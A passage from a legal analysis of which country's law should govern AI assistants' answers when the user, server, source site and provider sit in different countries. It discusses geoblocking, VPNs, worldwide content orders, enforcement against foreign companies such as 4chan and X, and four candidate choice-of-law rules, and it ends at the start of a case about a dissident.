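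An AI provider facing conflicting national laws can usually comply with both. Belgian law lets people read Anne Frank's manuscripts but doesn't require anyone to show them to readers in the Netherlands, so the provider could quote them at length for users in Belgium and summarize them briefly for users in the Netherlands. The US Supreme Court took a similar view of conflicts in *Hartford Fire* (1993). London reinsurers were sued under American antitrust law over agreements that they argued British law allowed. The Court saw no conflict that should stop the case, because British law did not require them to make those agreements.

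An order that applies worldwide is harder to reconcile with other countries' laws. In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, warned large technology companies that censoring Americans to satisfy a foreign government might violate American consumer-protection law. The commission would probably not win such a case, because the First Amendment protects many of a company's own choices about what to publish. But if a British court ordered a provider to remove an article from its answers everywhere, the provider could face penalties in Britain for refusing and an investigation in the United States for complying. An order limited to users in Britain would avoid most of that risk.

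### How far comity restrains a court

Comity is the restraint a court shows out of respect for another state's laws and interests. In *Hilton v. Guyot* (1895), the US Supreme Court described it as more than courtesy but less than an obligation. The Court declined to treat a French judgment against two New York merchants as conclusive, because French courts would not have done the same for an American judgment.

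Courts therefore decide for themselves how much deference comity requires. A judge can't normally rely on comity to ignore a statute that clearly applies abroad. It matters more when a statute is vague about its reach, or when the judge has discretion over how broad an order should be.

A state's restraint in regulating content published abroad protects foreign readers as well as foreign governments. Solmone (2020), in *The Respect for Freedom of Expression and the Exercise of State Jurisdiction*, points out that such regulation affects people elsewhere who are entitled to read the content under their own law. The Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network's *Geographic Scope of Content Restrictions* (2022) records two years of discussions among specialists. They generally agreed that a state should restrict content beyond its borders only in exceptional cases, but could not agree on what those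 cases are.

### Is it enough to block one country?

Canada's Supreme Court has gone furthest, upholding an order that Google remove a distributor's websites from its search results worldwide. Equustek, a small technology company in British Columbia, accused the distributor, Datalink, of relabeling one of its products and using its trade secrets to make a competing one. Datalink ignored court orders, left the province and kept selling online from an unknown location. Google removed 345 of Datalink's web pages from search results, but only on google.ca, and Datalink moved the offers to new pages. Equustek then obtained the worldwide order.

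The court upheld the order by seven votes to two in *Google Inc. v. Equustek Solutions Inc* (2017). The majority thought a block confined to Canada would have failed because foreign customers could keep buying and Canadians could find the websites through another version of Google. Switching to another version of Google is easier than using a VPN. The majority called the risk of a conflict with foreign law "theoretical" and invited Google to come back if it had evidence of one. The dissenters thought the order was in effect a final remedy and that Equustek had alternatives. McMillan's *The New Frontier of Jurisdiction* notes that they also mentioned comity but did not explore it.

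Google took up the invitation. In November 2017 a federal judge in California ruled that Section 230 made the order unenforceable in the United States. A British Columbia judge still refused to change the order in 2018, because nothing in American law required Google to list Datalink's websites. As in *Hartford Fire*, a foreign law that merely permitted the conduct did not create a conflict.

The CJEU was more cautious in *Google v CNIL* (2019). The French data protection authority, CNIL, had fined Google €100,000 for refusing to delist pages beyond the European versions of its search engine. Google had offered to filter results by the searcher's IP address as well. The Court held that EU law does not require worldwide delisting. It does require Google to delist across the whole EU and to prevent, or at least seriously discourage, people there from finding the links by searching for the name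 of the person who requested delisting. Google can meet this standard even if some people evade the restrictions with VPNs.

The Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network attributes the result to the EU having common privacy rules that the rest of the world does not share. But the Court left national authorities free to order worldwide delisting after weighing privacy against freedom of information. It took a similar approach nine days later in *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019). An Austrian politician wanted Facebook to remove a post calling her a "corrupt oaf", which Facebook had blocked only in Austria. The Court held that the e-commerce directive allows an Austrian court to order removal worldwide, within the limits of international law. It did not explain what those limits are, and its reasoning did not involve VPNs.

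VPNs were central to a dispute in Australia. On April 15, 2024, an attacker stabbed a bishop in Sydney during a livestreamed church service. *Global content orders* (2024), a legal analysis from Bond University, says the eSafety Commissioner sent removal notices to Meta and X the next day. Meta removed the video, while X only blocked it in Australia. The notice to X covered 65 posts and required "all reasonable steps" to make the video inaccessible to users in Australia. The eSafety Commissioner's *Applicants submissions Interlocutory Hearing* says Australians with a VPN could still watch it at about 60 of those posts. The Conversation's *Elon Musk says he won a battle for free speech in court* reports that the commissioner's barrister argued only a worldwide ban would be enough, because VPNs are so easy to buy.

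In *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024), Justice Kennett refused to extend a temporary order against X. The Nightly's *Aussie internet cop can't police the global web* reports that he accepted X could reasonably have removed the posts, as other companies had, but said "this is not the test". The legal question was what the statute let the commissioner demand. A&O Shearman's *Australia cannot censor the global internet* explains that he relied on comity, because the notice would have governed what an American company did in the United States and in every other country where it had servers. He thought Parliament would have had to say clearly that it intended this.

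The commissioner then made the narrower suggestion that X hide the video from anyone who appeared to be using a VPN, as iTnews' *eSafety wants X to block VPN users from seeing stabbing video* describes. That would have interfered less with other countries, though it would still have affected a Canadian who uses a VPN for privacy. She dropped the case in June 2024, so no court ruled on the suggestion.

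A tribunal in British Columbia reached the opposite result in 2025. It had ordered X to remove an intimate image of a person in the province that had been posted without consent. X hid the image only from users in Canada, and the tribunal held that this did not comply with its order. It imposed a penalty of C$100,000, which X challenged. The harm differs from that in the Australian case because even a geoblock that nobody could evade would leave the image visible to the person's friends and relatives abroad.

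The Canadian orders are easier to defend than they first appear, because few countries protect the sale of goods made with stolen trade secrets or the publication of intimate images without consent. Participants in the Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network were most willing to accept worldwide removal of content that countries agree is illegal, such as child abuse material, and much less willing for content that is illegal in only some countries, such as Holocaust denial. By that measure Kennett's caution was right, because the video, though disturbing, recorded a newsworthy event, and people in other countries were lawfully discussing it.

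Blocks limited to one country have drawbacks too, because they may help enforce an unjust law. In 2026 the American web host WP Engine blocked Russian visitors from a website that tracks tyranny, without a court order, according to the Human Rights Foundation's *HRF Condemns WP Engine for Blocking the Tyranny Tracker in Russia* (2026). Readers elsewhere could still open the site, but Russians had the most reason to read it.

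### What an order against an assistant would have to cover

Suppose the accountant in Utrecht gets a Dutch order requiring the provider to stop telling people she took bribes. If the order lists only the newspaper's web address, it will fail much as Google's removal of 345 pages did, because the model can search again and find the accusation on another site. An effective order would have to cover three parts of the system.

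| Part of the system | What the provider would have to do | Effect on users outside the Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Index | Delete the stored page, or mark it as unavailable for Dutch users | Deletion affects everyone, but a marker need not |
| Live fetch | Refuse to open the page for Dutch users | None, if the system checks the user's location before fetching |
| Answer | Check the draft for the accusation, whatever its source | None, if the check applies only to Dutch users |

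The AI system's answer matters most, since it is what damages the claimant's reputation. A rule that covered only the search index or the fetching of pages would miss text that another search company supplied or an article already in the conversation. But filtering answers requires judging their meaning. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek*, the CJEU allowed orders against posts with equivalent content only if the wording stayed essentially the same and Facebook did not have to make its own legal assessment. A language model can recognize a paraphrase more easily than Facebook's software could in 2019, but it could also wrongly suppress the sentence "a Dutch court found that she did not take bribes."

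The provider could make all these changes from wherever it controls the system. Similar reasoning formed part of the decision in *Equustek*. Law Times' *Injunction with worldwide effect was only to way to protect* notes that the order required Google to make changes only where it controlled its search engine, and that it could make them easily. The server's location in Belgium would therefore not be an obstacle to a Dutch order, provided the court had power over the company.

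An assistant also strengthens the Australian commissioner's argument about VPNs, because it lets a user get past a website's geoblock without special software. A court might conclude that a website can no longer comply by blocking one country. The better response would be a second order that requires the assistant's provider to block the article for local users only. The provider usually knows more than the website about where the reader is, so it can exclude one country more accurately. Removing the article everywhere because assistants can reach it would deny it to Belgian readers even though the provider can block it locally.

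A worldwide order against an assistant should therefore be rare. The accountant could justify one more easily than the Fonds could, because she has a reputation to protect abroad, though a Dutch judge would still have to consider whether Belgian law protects the newspaper's report. The EU's Digital Services Act also supports limiting such orders, since it requires that authorities' orders against illegal content reach no further than strictly necessary.

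### Making a foreign company pay

If the provider ignores the order, the accountant needs assets to seize. This is fairly simple within the EU. A court judgment from Utrecht is enforceable in Ireland with few formalities, so the accountant can reach an Irish subsidiary's bank account. Courts must sometimes refuse enforcement, though. A Spanish court awarded Real Madrid €300,000 over a report in the French newspaper *Le Monde* that linked the club to a doctor involved in doping. In *Real Madrid v Le Monde* (2024), the CJEU held that French courts must refuse to enforce such an award to the extent that it would manifestly breach the freedom of the press.

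To enforce a judgment against an American company with no assets in Europe, she would have to go to an American court, where the SPEECH Act of 2010 would probably block enforcement. Congress passed the act after a Saudi businessman won a libel case in England against the American author Rachel Ehrenfeld, whose book had sold 23 copies there. It bars American courts from recognizing a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech at least as much as American law does or the defendant would have lost under American law anyway. The foreign court's jurisdiction must also meet American standards of due process, and a judgment against an online service must be consistent with Section 230.

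The SPEECH Act allows the losing party in a foreign defamation case to ask an American court to declare the judgment unenforceable, without waiting for the winner to try to collect. In *Trout Point Lodge v. Handshoe* (2013), a federal appeals court relied on the Act when it refused to enforce a Nova Scotia judgment against a blogger in Mississippi. The Act does not apply to copyright judgments, privacy judgments or regulatory fines.

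The Fonds would therefore have a better chance than the accountant. In *Viewfinder* (2007), French fashion houses tried to enforce a French judgment in New York against a website that had published photographs of their shows. The Second Circuit told the trial court to examine whether the photographs would have been fair use and whether French law gave comparable protection, rather than reject the judgment outright. A Dutch judgment over several copied diary entries might pass that test, but one over a close paraphrase for a student might not.

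Regulators have fewer options, because courts traditionally don't collect another state's fines. Regulators therefore depend on the money, staff or access to customers that a company has in their territory. Brazil used all three against X in 2024. X closed its Brazilian office in August, saying that Justice Alexandre de Moraes had threatened its legal representative with arrest. He then blocked X in Brazil and froze the accounts of Starlink, another company led by Elon Musk. He also set a fine of 50,000 reais a day for people who used a VPN to reach X. X paid its own fines, appointed a new representative and returned in October.

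These measures can work, but they also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. Starlink was a separate company, and millions of Brazilians lost a service they used lawfully. Blocking a whole assistant over some of its answers would raise the same objection, especially if people depend on it for work.

### Ofcom and 4chan

4chan, an American message board, has nothing that Ofcom, the British regulator, could seize. It has over 20 million monthly visitors, about 1.4 million of them in Britain, according to Katten's *Dear Ofcom your case is legally void*. In 2025 Ofcom asked it for an assessment of the risk from illegal content and for information about its revenue. 4chan refused, and that October Ofcom fined it £20,000, plus daily penalties that eventually added £6,000. In March 2026 Ofcom fined it another £520,000, mostly for not checking ages to keep children away from pornography.

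4chan and another American forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in Washington in August 2025. Their lawyer, Byrne, writes in *The Ofcom Files* that they wanted a ruling that Ofcom's orders were void on American soil and an injunction against enforcing them there. Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on September 15, 2026. American law generally protects foreign governments and their agencies from lawsuits. He rejected the argument that an exception for commercial activity applied, because Ofcom was regulating rather than trading. He said the companies wanted to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield" (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*).

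The judge also said that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution, and he cited a 1995 decision that rejected a British libel judgment on that ground. He added that courts need not enforce foreign penal judgments in any event. His remarks don't bind a later court, and he did not decide whether Ofcom's demands violate the First Amendment. But his remarks suggest that Ofcom would struggle to collect in America even if its rules were compatible with free speech.

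*Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) treats the matter as over. On October 20, Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee that if foreign courts stood in the way, Ofcom might at some point have to accept that it could not recover the money. Her concession concerned collecting fines, not whether the law applies. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report of the same hearing that companies had paid only two of eleven fines since March 2025. Four of the websites had blocked Britain, and three were still running unchanged. 4chan's lawyer answered a renewed demand for payment with an AI-generated picture of a hamster, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*.

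Ofcom's best argument is that 4chan serves 1.4 million people in Britain and could escape its duties by blocking them. Britain isn't trying to decide what Americans may read. 4chan can answer that it has no British staff, servers or property, and that it might have to block users in every other country that imposes similar duties. That could be a serious burden for a volunteer forum, but blocking one country is a small burden for a site of 4chan's size. It is therefore reasonable for Britain to make rules for the service, although its power to enforce them is weak.

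Besides imposing fines, Ofcom can ask a British court to make payment companies and advertisers stop dealing with a website, or to make internet providers block it. Byrne writes that 4chan has already accounted for the possibility of a block, which he regards as Britain censoring its own people. Yet his own figures suggest that Ofcom has considerable influence abroad, since he counts about 200 American platforms that received its demands and only four that refused.

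Large companies mostly challenge Ofcom, the British regulator, in British courts. Meta, TikTok and X contested its demands for data on how many users had seen harmful content and lost in the High Court in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog over online safety* (2026). That month, Meta was separately contesting fines based on worldwide revenue, according to Law360's *Meta Challenges Ofcom's Worldwide Revenue Fine Formula*.

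Like Meta and unlike 4chan, the main AI companies have British offices and paying customers. If Ofcom ever had 4chan blocked, a British user could still ask an assistant to summarize a 4chan thread, and the provider's server in Virginia would open it unaffected by the block. Ofcom could do little more to 4chan, but it could fine the provider and expect to collect. Enforcement is therefore likely to fall on the provider even when the complaint is about the source site.

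### American shield laws

Byrne and others want Congress to go further than the SPEECH Act. Two federal bills, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would remove foreign censors' immunity and let Americans sue them in federal court. The GRANITE Act was before the House and the Senate in October 2026.

Wyoming legislators have considered a state bill with the same name, which would also let people sue foreign governments that try to enforce censorship against them. A state can tell its own courts and officials not to help a foreign regulator, but it can't remove the regulator's immunity, because a federal statute governs lawsuits against foreign states nationwide. A Wyoming company suing Ofcom under the state law would face the same obstacle that 4chan faced in Washington.

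Supporters of the bill argue that a purely defensive law, which helps only once a foreign regulator tries to collect, gives little protection. Fines accumulate in the meantime, executives may hesitate to travel, and a small company may give in rather than pay lawyers. This criticism is fair, but removing immunity invites retaliation. American agencies also regulate foreign companies, for example through sanctions, and would be exposed if other countries copied the bill. It would also be odd for an American court to award damages against Ofcom for an order that only limited what a website showed to people in Britain. A law that stopped American courts from enforcing foreign speech penalties would meet most of the supporters' concerns with much less risk.

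The dispute has spread beyond the courts. In December 2025 the State Department restricted visas for Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, and several campaigners against online hate. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused them of belonging to a "global censorship-industrial complex". Kaye (2026), a former UN expert on freedom of expression, replies in *The Trump Lie About Europe and Why it Matters* that there is no censorship and no discrimination between viewpoints. Kaye adds that European governments have been responding to far-right parties and Russian proxies who use social media to stir up hatred and violence.

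European law requires companies to remove some speech that the First Amendment would protect, but many European rules have little to do with opinions. In December 2025, for example, the EU fined X €120 million over misleading verification badges, records of advertisements and researchers' access to data.

### A government that retrieves blocked pages

The State Department has also planned a portal, freedom.gov, through which people in Europe and elsewhere could see content their governments have banned. Officials discussed including a VPN that would make users appear to be in the United States, according to a February 2026 Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle as *US Plans Online Portal To Bypass Content Bans in Europe and Elsewhere*. A spokesperson denied that the department had a circumvention program specific to Europe, but said it supported tools such as VPNs.

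The New World's *Trump's Freedom website is a let-down* found little on the portal in August beyond the message "Freedom is coming." The portal had still not opened by late September.

The portal's supporters see it as a continuation of American programs that helped people in China and Iran get past censorship. The comparison is fair when a European uses the portal to read a political article that was unlawfully suppressed, but much less so when someone uses it to find terrorist propaganda. Eisendrath (2026) objects in *Public diplomacy in the Trump era. All hate, all the time* that the government ended a program of decentralized tools for activists under repressive regimes and replaced it with a system that sends users through its own network. People in Iran would have good reason to prefer the older tools, since a central service is easier to block and requires them to trust the American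 government with their traffic. Kenneth Propp, a former State Department official, told Reuters that Europeans would see the portal as an attempt to frustrate their national laws.

If the portal launched and a reader in Amsterdam used it to view Anne Frank's manuscripts, the legal position would depend partly on the portal's design. If it worked only as a VPN, the CJEU's ruling on VPN providers suggests that the State Department would merely be supplying a tool. If it used an AI assistant to fetch the text and write answers, the department itself would be giving readers access, and a private company that did the same might infringe Dutch copyright.

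The Fonds would probably still be unable to sue the State Department in the Netherlands. Dutch courts, like American ones, distinguish a foreign state's governmental acts from its commercial ones, and a free service that exists to promote foreign policy looks governmental. The State Department would then have the kind of immunity in Dutch courts that Ofcom had in Washington. American law lets copyright owners seek compensation from the federal government, but not for claims that arise in a foreign country. The Fonds might therefore recover something for copies made on an American server, but nothing for the delivery to Dutch readers.

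The Dutch government could protest to Washington and seek to have local internet access providers block the portal. It might also act against private contractors with European offices, although they could claim to share the American government's immunity. The United States would reply that it merely answers requests, using servers on American soil. Sending a web page to someone who requested it probably doesn't count as enforcing American law on Dutch territory, which international law would forbid. A private AI company could not easily gain the government's immunity by routing requests through the portal, since it would still be selling the answer to the user in Amsterdam.

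## Four candidate rules for the governing law

In a dispute over freedom.gov, the American government would point to where the servers are and the Dutch government to where the readers are. Each would pick one link between the content and a country and treat it as decisive. An AI assistant's answer has four such links, so a court or legislature could adopt any of four simple rules:

- User's location: the law of the country where the user physically is when the answer arrives.
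- Server's location: the law of the country where the machine that requests the page stands when it makes the request.
- Source site's country: the law of the country where the site's publisher is established.
- Provider's home or chosen law: the law of the country where the provider has its headquarters, or of the country its terms of use select.

Stated this strictly, each rule would apply one country's law to both the fetch and the answer and exclude all other countries' laws. Courts do not currently work this way, since they often consider copying, access and delivery separately. But a provider has only a few seconds to decide what its system may write, so a single law would be convenient.

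### Johnson and Post against Goldsmith

In the 1990s legal scholars argued about whether any country's law suited the internet. Johnson and Post (1996) argued in *Law And Borders* that none did. They thought borders work because people notice when they cross one and because most acts mainly affect people nearby. They argued that neither is true online, where a website in Brazil affects Brazilians no more than one in Belgium does.

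Minnesota's attorney general claimed power over a foreign gambling page because people in Minnesota could open it. Johnson and Post replied that Singapore or Iraq could claim power over American companies on the same grounds. They also expected blocking to fail, because a determined user could "reconfigure his connection so as to appear to reside in a different location". They wanted states to treat cyberspace as a separate place, let its users and operators make the rules there, and step in only to protect vital local interests.

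Two years later, Goldsmith replied in *Against Cyberanarchy* that the people at each end of a connection are still in real countries, and that a country where harm occurs has a legitimate interest in preventing it. Lawyers had long since stopped believing that every cross-border event has one governing law. One of his examples was *Hartford Fire*, which applied American antitrust law to agreements made in London. Goldsmith thought this overlap between countries' laws was tolerable because a state can usually enforce its law only against people who have a presence or property there.

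Johnson and Post would reject the four rules because they thought no country had a special claim to govern online conduct, while Goldsmith would reject them because he thought several countries could have such a claim at once.

In *Against "Against Cyberanarchy"*, Post (2002) accepted that one online sale may be no harder to place than one sale by mail, but argued that "scale matters". He imagined a map showing every event that affects someone in Singapore. In 1450 almost all the points would have been in or near Singapore, and they would still have clustered there in 1950. Points for online events would be scattered across the world.

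Post's legal example was a 1995 case against Netcom, an internet access company. A critic of Scientology had posted the church's copyrighted texts to a discussion group, and Netcom's computers copied them automatically, as did every other computer that carried the group. Existing law seemed to make Netcom an infringer. The judge declined to hold it directly liable, because the same reasoning would have made the operators of all those other computers liable too. The court in *Cartoon Network* later drew on that ruling when considering whose "volitional conduct" caused a copy.

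Technology has since strengthened Goldsmith's argument. In *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Geographical Identification, and Blocking Technology* (The Volokh Conspiracy), he and Eugene Volokh describe how internet companies routinely use location to choose advertisements, set prices, detect fraud and comply with the law. But AI assistants revive part of Johnson and Post's argument, because they make users appear to websites to be somewhere else, even when the users aren't trying to hide their location.

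Post's map also looks different for an assistant, because a web page can affect readers anywhere, while an answer goes to one person whose country the provider can usually estimate. But his point about scale is still good, because a worldwide provider would have to apply many countries' laws to millions of answers.

### The user's location

The argument for following the user's law has four steps:

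1. A state has a legitimate interest in what people receive on its territory.
2. Restricted content does most of its harm where somebody reads it.
3. The provider chose to serve people in that country and can usually tell when a user is there.
4. It can therefore obey that country's law for those users without changing what people elsewhere read.

Applying the law of the user's location works well for Anne Frank's diary, because Dutch copyright limits what reaches Amsterdam without restricting a reader in Antwerp. It works less well for privacy. If somebody in Texas asks about a surgeon in Munich, Texas law applies, even though the surgeon has rights under the GDPR. None of the four rules takes into account the country of the person an answer describes, a factor that *eDate* made central to jurisdiction over online defamation.

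A more serious objection is that the rule gives bad laws the same force as good ones. If a government banned reports of a protest in its country, a provider in Dublin would have to hide them from people there. Goldsmith would answer that whether a state may regulate something is a separate question from whether its regulation is good. He explicitly left out limits based on human rights.

That answer is logically sound but does little to help a provider decide whether to show the news. The rule therefore needs an exception for restrictions that violate international human rights law. Experts convened by the Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network set a similar condition for any restriction that reaches beyond a state's borders, and added that the state must have a high standard of due process for deciding what is illegal.

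### The server's location

Supporters of a server rule would argue that a state may govern machines on its territory, that the fetch happens at a definite place, and that this place is the only location the source site can check. If the law of that place governed everything, the provider would always know which law to follow without needing to know anything about the user, which would protect users' privacy.

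The EU has used a similar rule for satellite television since 1993. Under its satellite and cable directive, a broadcast to several member states counts for copyright purposes as taking place only where the broadcaster sends the signal up to the satellite. A channel can therefore clear the rights in that one country instead of in every country where viewers receive it.

A provider can choose where to put its servers. *The role of geoblocking in the Internet legal landscape* (Trimble, 2016) points out that locating online acts at the server therefore lets companies choose which law governs those acts. The courts in *Football Dataco* and *Spanski* rejected server-based arguments partly for this reason.

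A server rule could include an exception for locations chosen to evade the law. Dow Jones proposed such an exception in *Gutnick*, but the judges thought it would cause too much uncertainty. The satellite directive instead deals with evasion through minimum rights for authors, which the member states agreed on first, and a fallback for signals sent from countries outside the EU that protect authors less. A server rule could therefore work among countries with nearly identical laws, but it fails in the Anne Frank case because Dutch and Belgian law differ on the point in dispute.

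American law has already moved away from server location in deciding when the government can obtain stored data. In 2013 the United States government obtained a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails, which the company stored in Dublin. Microsoft argued that the search would take place in Ireland, while the government argued that it would take place in the United States, where Microsoft would hand over the emails. An appeals court sided with Microsoft, but in 2018 Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires providers to produce data they control wherever they store it.

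Under Korean law, the server's location is relevant but not decisive. Jeon explains that an AI company using American servers commits any infringement in the United States, so a Korean court cannot base jurisdiction on the defendant having acted in Korea. The court may still have jurisdiction because the result occurred in Korea or because the company directed its service there, for example by accepting Korean credit cards for ChatGPT Plus.

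### The source site's country

Under this rule, the law of the source's country would govern the content wherever the user reads it. The argument for the rule is fairness to publishers. A newspaper in Antwerp knows Belgian law, decides what to print under it and cannot control who repeats the story. On this view, if Belgium allows the article, faithfully passing it on should not become unlawful merely because an assistant delivers it to a reader in another country.

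The EU has given broadcasters a limited benefit of this kind. Under a 2019 directive, when a broadcaster puts its radio programs and some of its television programs online, the copyright-relevant acts count as taking place only in the member state where it has its principal establishment. But that rule covers the broadcaster's own service, and protecting a publisher from foreign law is a weak reason to protect another company that profits from the publisher's content.

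The rule can also restrict readers for no good reason. If Dutch law governed because the Stichting is in Amsterdam, an assistant could not quote the manuscripts at length even to a reader in Antwerp, where the diary is free to copy. If the court looked instead to the Belgian association that holds the domain, even Dutch readers could have the whole text. Every reader's access would depend on which partner counted as the website's publisher.

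An answer may also combine a Belgian article, an American blog and a Japanese company's press release. Applying the law of each sentence's own source would work for a long quotation, but not for a sentence based on three pages or for a false claim that appears in none of the sources, as in the Munich case against Google.

The source site's country has a better claim over access to the site's computers. If a fetcher breaks through a login in Belgium, the Belgian authorities have a good reason to apply their computer-misuse law, whatever the user later reads. But this only supports applying the source's law to the break-in, and doesn't settle which law governs the answer.

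### The provider's home or chosen law

Of the four rules, a provider would probably prefer the one that applies the law of its home country. It sells one product worldwide, its home government can compel it to obey, and with a single law to follow, it would not have to study the others. Small companies would gain the most because they cannot hire lawyers in every country.

Trimble compares this approach to the law of the sea. A ship registers in one country and sails the high seas under that country's law, and some jurisdictions have licensed online casinos on the assumption that a license works the same way. But the analogy also supports the other side, because a ship that enters another country's territorial waters comes under that country's jurisdiction as well as that of its flag country. An assistant that answers a subscriber in Amsterdam looks more like a ship in a Dutch harbor than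 one on the high seas.

People who have no contract with the provider also have no reason to accept its home law. Neither the Fonds nor the accountant in Utrecht chose California law. A provider might reply that they can sue at its headquarters, where any judgment would be easy to enforce. That would help a large publisher much more than an accountant, who might also find that the provider's home law gives her no claim.

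The home-law rule can also impose one country's strict laws on users in another. The diary's American copyright lasts until 2042, so an American provider would have to withhold long quotations from Belgians, who can lawfully copy the text. A Chinese provider would have to apply Chinese censorship to a student in Rotterdam. The experts in the Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network concluded that a company's incorporation in a country should not by itself entitle that country to impose its law on lawful content posted elsewhere.

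#### What a governing-law clause can settle

Companies often specify in their terms which country's or state's law governs the relationship. Goldsmith's example was Dell's website, which applied Texas law to customers worldwide. He distinguished default law, which the parties may replace by agreement, from mandatory law, which applies whatever they have agreed. A governing-law clause mostly works for default law.

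Courts in most countries accept choice-of-law clauses, according to GPSolo (2025), an American Bar Association magazine, but companies cannot use them to escape mandatory rules on consumer protection, privacy, competition or crime. Most companies choose their home law because they know it and can easily show a connection to it. The choice can matter because German law, for example, invalidates many of the liability limits that sellers commonly write into contracts under Californian law.

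Suppose an American provider's terms choose Californian law and a Dutch subscriber sues because the assistant gave a wrong answer. The clause could affect how a court interprets the contract and whether it finds that the provider broke a promise about accuracy. But if the provider directs its service at the Netherlands, the EU's Rome I Regulation lets a consumer keep the protection of Dutch mandatory rules. In *Verein für Konsumenteninformation v Amazon* (2016), the CJEU held that a clause choosing the seller's law is unfair if it misleads consumers into thinking that only that law protects them.

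The clause cannot bind people outside the contract. Under the Rome II Regulation, an agreement on which law governs a non-contractual claim may not harm third parties' rights, and no such agreement is allowed for copyright infringement. The provider and its user also cannot remove Ofcom's power over the service by agreement.

A provider could ask users to promise not to use the assistant to bypass geoblocks, and to compensate the provider if they do. At most, that promise would let the provider close an account or recover money from a subscriber. The Fonds could still sue the provider, and a court might find it unfair to make a consumer pay for a copyright dispute that the assistant's own choice of page caused.

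Source sites have terms too. Trimble quotes those of the German television station Sat.1, which forbid users to "alter, evade or otherwise disregard" its geoblocking. Such a term might give the station a contract claim against a viewer who evades the geoblocking with a VPN. It is less likely to bind an AI provider whose fetcher opened a single page without loading the terms, although GPSolo notes that people can sometimes accept terms just by using a website after seeing them.

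### Six hard cases

The four rules often agree when the user, server, publisher and provider are all in one country. The table covers cases where they are not. Unless otherwise noted, the server is in Belgium and the provider is American.

| Case | User's location | Server's location | Source site's country | Provider's home or chosen law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Belgian subscriber spends a week in Amsterdam | Dutch law for that week | Belgian law, as at home | The trip changes nothing | The trip changes nothing |
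| A user in Amsterdam connects through a VPN in Brussels | Dutch law, though the provider sees a Belgian address | Belgian law | The VPN changes nothing | The VPN changes nothing |
| The provider moves its servers to a permissive country | The move changes nothing | The permissive country's law | The move changes nothing | No change, unless it also moves its headquarters or rewrites its terms |
| The provider cached a Belgian article before a Dutch court ordered a block | Dutch law when the answer arrives | The law of the place where the crawler ran | Belgian law | American law |
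| A dissident asks about news that the local government bans | The censor's law | Belgian law | The law of the news site's country | American law |
| An agent in the user's own browser opens the page in Amsterdam | Dutch law | Dutch law | The device changes nothing | American law |

#### The traveler

In *CJEU Judgment on Geoblocking & Standards for Knowledge of Foreign Copyright Laws*, Trimble (2026) describes a passenger at Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport who tried to open the manuscripts site and found it blocked. She then connected through a VPN server in Belgium and reached the page where visitors confirm their location. The CJEU did not decide whether a reader who continues past that page would be liable.

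Under the user's-location rule, a Belgian visiting the Netherlands for a few days who asks an assistant about the diary is subject to Dutch law and loses access to long quotations that were available at home. The rule is consistent, but it inconveniences travelers. The EU addressed the same problem for paid streaming with a regulation that, since 2018, has required services such as Netflix to let subscribers watch their usual films while temporarily in another member state. The regulation treats the viewing as taking place only in the country where the subscriber lives.

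The regulation probably does not cover AI assistants, because it applies to services whose main feature is access to protected works or broadcasts. Legislators could extend the idea to them. A provider would then need to know where users currently are and where they live, which it could check for paying customers but hardly for anonymous users.

#### The VPN user and "cybertravel"

In 2012 Trimble published an article about "cybertravel", her term for evading geolocation to use the internet as if from another place. According to a review on Jotwell, a website where law professors recommend one another's work, she reasoned from physical travel that if people may go to Belgium and read what is lawful there, perhaps they should sometimes be allowed to visit Belgium online. She proposed a "digital passport" that would carry a user's rights and duties, based on residence or nationality, from one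 website to the next. She acknowledged that the passport would seriously threaten privacy.

In a 2017 student note, Nowicki applies the comparison to § 1201, the American rule against circumvention. He concedes that its wording seems to forbid infringing cybertravel, but asks courts to treat users as if they were physically where they appear to be. The Dutch user with a VPN in Brussels would then be in Belgium for legal purposes.

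A VPN user differs from a Dutch tourist reading the diary in an Antwerp library, though the comparison is appealing because nobody objects to the tourist. The tourist has to obey Belgian law, and the Belgian police can enforce it, while the VPN user stays in Amsterdam, out of their reach. Travel also takes time and money, which leaves the Dutch copyright with some value. If every Dutch reader could count as being in Belgium by turning on a VPN, that copyright, which lasts until 2037, would be worth very little online.

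The comparison is even weaker for someone using an assistant. People who turn on a VPN choose a country, but someone who asks an assistant a question usually doesn't know where the server is, so it would be odd to treat them as having traveled there.

For the VPN case, a sensible version of the user's-location rule would separate which law applies from whether the provider is responsible for breaking it. Dutch law would apply because the reader is in Amsterdam, but the provider would have a defense if it had made a reasonable effort to find out where the reader was. Goldsmith and Volokh suggest a similar defense for American state laws, since geolocation can help with compliance without being perfect.

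#### The permissive country

A provider that moves its servers to a country with weak copyright benefits immediately only under the server rule. It could change a chosen-law clause even more easily, because editing the terms costs less than moving a data center.

Goldsmith thought that moving offshore was an old problem. Western stations once broadcast into the Soviet bloc from outside its reach, and companies reincorporate abroad to avoid rules they dislike. The familiar answer, in his view, was that a state can still act against people, equipment and money inside its borders. A Dutch court could reach an AI provider's Dutch subscribers, and usually some of its revenue, wherever the provider moves its servers.

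#### The cached page

The cached article shows that a rule must specify a date as well as a place. Suppose a crawler copied the Antwerp newspaper's story about the accountant in March, a Dutch court ordered the newspaper to block it in June, and a user in Utrecht asks about her in July. A server rule could judge the matter as of March, when the copying was lawful, or it could apply the law of the country where the copy is stored now, which might not be the country where it was stored in March.

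A better approach is to judge the answer by the law in force on the day it reaches the user, because that is when it can damage the accountant's reputation. Refreshing the cache would not be enough to comply, since a crawler in Belgium would still be able to open the article. The provider would need to check from the Netherlands or learn about the judgment from the accountant.

#### The dissident

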